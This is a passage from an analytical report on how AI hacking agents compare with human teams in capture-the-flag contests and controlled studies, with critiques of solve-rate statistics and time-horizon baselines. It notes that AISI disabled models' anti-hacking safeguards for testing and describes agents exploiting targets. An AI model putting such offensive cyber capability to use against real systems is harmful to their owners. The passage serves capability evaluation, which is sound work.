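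AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public might not get the same results. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, says that this slightly older model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

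In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators now need to test agents against people actively defending a system. Such tests cost more and are harder to build, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

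## How other contests compared AI with people

CAI's 859th place at Cyber Apocalypse depended on the agent, the difficulty of the puzzles and who else had entered. One scoreboard can't separate these influences, but other contests and studies from 2025 and 2026 used designs that partly separate them.

### One model in many contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Claude came 30th in one of them, the AI vs. Humans pilot. The other six were very different from one another.

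| Contest | Entrants or level | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western qualifier | College teams defending networks | Not applicable | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF | Aimed at high school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western regional | College teams that had qualified | Not applicable | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF | Expert | 0 | None reported |
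| DEF CON CTF qualifier | Expert | 0 | None reported |
| Airbnb's contest | Invited technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude finished in the top 3% at PicoCTF, or the top 5% of teams that solved anything. Less than three weeks later, it solved nothing at PlaidCTF. The most likely explanation is that PicoCTF has puzzles for beginners, while PlaidCTF has very few easy ones. About 70% of the PlaidCTF teams also scored zero. A percentile from one contest therefore can't be applied to another, so CAI's place in the top 21.5% of active teams describes only its performance at Cyber Apocalypse.

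The two defense contests show how the opposition affected Claude's results. In the first, Claude had an outdated tool for running commands, and the organizers attacked it less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. In the second, it had better tools and coped well with a complicated network, but it ranked lower relative to the field because the other teams were stronger.

At Airbnb's contest, Claude solved 13 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and dropped to 39th. This makes it more plausible that CAI would have slowed sharply at Cyber Apocalypse even if its makers had kept it running.

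Claude's tools changed during Anthropic's series of contests, so the agent wasn't the same throughout. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher typed the puzzles into a chat window, and sped up once it could use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Watching the runs also revealed failures that a rank wouldn't show. In a defense contest, one server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish, drawn in text characters, filled the limited amount of text Claude could process at once. The software then summarized the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log in.

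### Separate scoreboards for the same puzzles

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 gave AI teams and human-only teams the same 36 challenges in separate events. Many more AI teams took part than at Cyber Apocalypse, so the results depend less on the quality of a few agents. Hack The Box published the figures in March 2026 in its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*.

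The company counts 156 registered AI teams, of which 120 attempted at least one challenge and 87 solved at least one. Of the 1,337 human-only teams, 958 attempted at least one challenge and 441 solved at least one. The report gives the share of attempting teams that solved a challenge as 73.3% for AI teams and 46% for human-only teams, although 87 out of 120 is 72.5%.

Some of these teams had only one member. In *Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025*, a solo entrant describes finishing in the top four of "1337 players". A lone player had 72 hours to cover nine subject areas, while an AI team could work on many puzzles at once, as 0ca did by spreading them across six machines.

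The report's headline claim is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams. To calculate this, Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve one challenge, while 4% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 1.2 and 4, which average 2.6, but the average AI team has solved only about 1.25 times as many challenges as the average human team.

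The same report also makes a simpler comparison of solve rates, 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams (a ratio of 1.7), among teams that solved at least one challenge. Excluding the teams that solved none removes much of the AI advantage, because they made up more than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge but only about a quarter of the AI teams. Teams that scored nothing posed the same problem for comparisons at Cyber Apocalypse.

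The AI advantage was also smaller among stronger teams. The ratio was 3.2 overall, 2.84 in the top quarter of each group, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. The last figure depends on only six AI teams (5% of 120).

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human-only teams, which made it more likely that one of them would be exceptional. Still, there were three challenges that no AI team solved. Two involved taking over a running program, and the third was about blockchain. 0ca reports that the top human team solved all three.

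The evidence on speed is less consistent. By median solve time, the top 5% of AI teams were about four times as fast as the top 5% of human-only teams. Hack The Box puts the AI speed advantage across all teams at 43%, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average. Both could be right if some AI runs took very long, because such runs raise an average but hardly affect a median. Hack The Box also says in a press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

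NeuroGrid did not measure what AI could do alone. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having a "human in the loop", and the amount of human help varied. 0ca, who came fifth, solved five further challenges by working more interactively with Claude in a code editor, during a phase of the run that 0ca labels "Human-in-the-Loop".

0ca's result also depended on money. The first model 0ca used was free and solved eight challenges. 0ca waited until the last day to try OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex, which solved four more, two of them rated "Hard". 0ca later regretted having been so cautious. A less cautious entrant with the same models might have ranked higher.

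The report advises employers to train staff in both security and directing agents, and Hack The Box sells AI training and testing. This is a reason to be wary of the choice of 3.2 as the headline figure, though not to doubt the counts.

### Controlled comparisons

Researchers can remove some of these differences by running their own contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour event at the university William & Mary with 17 newly written challenges. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined a study in which they could use a chat assistant based on three Claude models. The researchers also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, each running on the same three models.

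The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used $95 of computing. Since the people in the study had access to the same models, the result suggests that the models performed better with a good harness than with most of the people using them. But the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the human field was inexperienced. Seventeen of the 41 people studied had never played in a CTF.

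The study also separates the model's effect from the harness's. The best agent's score fell to 1,100 when the agent ran on the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. With the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, general-purpose assistants beat agents built for CTFs. The specialized agents had restricted tools, including a network tool that could not exchange messages back and forth with a server. Palisade's harness had a similar weakness at Cyber Apocalypse.

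The research organization RAND tested people first and AI agents later. In the first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours and help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the AI help. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

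This is a much larger change than one would expect from a fixed group of people practicing for a few months. RAND's design can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of replacing a chatbot with an agent that runs its own commands. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that switching to an agent matters by itself. One of RAND's models also accidentally benefited from progress that a different model had already made against a target, which it found and used. That saved time and money, so the reported cost may be a little low.

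### Mixed teams and the human baseline

By 2026, it was hard to find a strong field of human players who were not using AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents at the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the company's contest for businesses in May. Those teams included 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100.

The agent accounts earned 4.6% of all points. That is probably less than AI's full contribution, because a player who solved a puzzle with a chatbot could submit the flag from an ordinary account. Hack The Box acknowledges the results do not prove that agents made the leading teams stronger. Good teams may simply have adopted agents earlier.

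Whether AI help changes a team's solving time matters more for Palisade's method than whether it causes the team to win. If AI help halved every human solving time, the 50% time horizon would also halve, even though the agent being measured had not changed. A real improvement in AI could then go unnoticed because the people it was measured against had also sped up.

AI help probably saves the most time on challenges that AI can already solve. In the extreme case, a player pastes in the challenge and waits. Tang and colleagues found that participants often did roughly this. Most had planned to work through problems together with the assistant, but they most commonly handed over the whole challenge with an instruction like "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, players typically returned with its output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. When players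 work this way, their recorded solve times largely measure how long the model took.

Solving times have fallen at Hack The Box's yearly contest for companies. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Two teams completed every challenge in 2024, and 15 did in 2026. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause, but the challenges and the competitors also changed, and its data can't separate these effects.

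Palisade's choice of the top 1% of teams makes the problem worse, because the strongest teams were also the most likely to have agents in 2026. The original estimate from March 2025 is probably less affected. RAND's participants gained little from chatbots released months after Cyber Apocalypse, so the weaker chatbots available in March may not have distorted the human times much. However, expert players may have gained more from them than RAND's participants did.

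Organizers have tried to preserve a human-only ranking. HFCTF, the contest at the Canadian security conference Hackfest, had separate AI and No-AI scoreboards in 2026. Its team lead, dax, reports in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (2026) that twice as many players chose the No-AI side. UMassCTF (2026) offered an "Old Fashioned" division with the same challenges and infrastructure as its regular one. Contests like these could provide the human times that Palisade's method needs, along with results from their AI divisions for comparison.

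Contests that restrict AI use would be small samples, however, and they depend on players' honesty. Fewer than 250 people attended HFCTF. The staff had to act as "AI police" and question teams they suspected of cheating, which made some of the volunteers uncomfortable. Players also complained that the rule against giving parts of a challenge to AI tools was unclear. For its company contest, Hack The Box reserved the right to ask teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions. An evaluator could ask the same of the top 1% of teams, which at Cyber Apocalypse would have meant interviewing 40 to 81 teams.

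Other organizers want to abandon the jeopardy format. In mid-2026 the security company OtterSec set up a $100,000 fund for contests that remain competitive when everyone uses AI. Debono (2026) argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that jeopardy rankings increasingly reflect how much a team can spend on AI, and that the leading teams' margin over the rest of the top ten has been narrowing. He favors challenges that score teams against one another. In one he designed, teams reverse-engineered a shooting game and built bots to beat the other players.

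Such contests might measure human skill better, but they would be less useful for estimating time horizons, which requires scoring every attempt as a success or a failure. The Jeopardy format may remain in use anyway. When HFCTF tried two other scoring systems in 2026, dax found that most players preferred the classic one.
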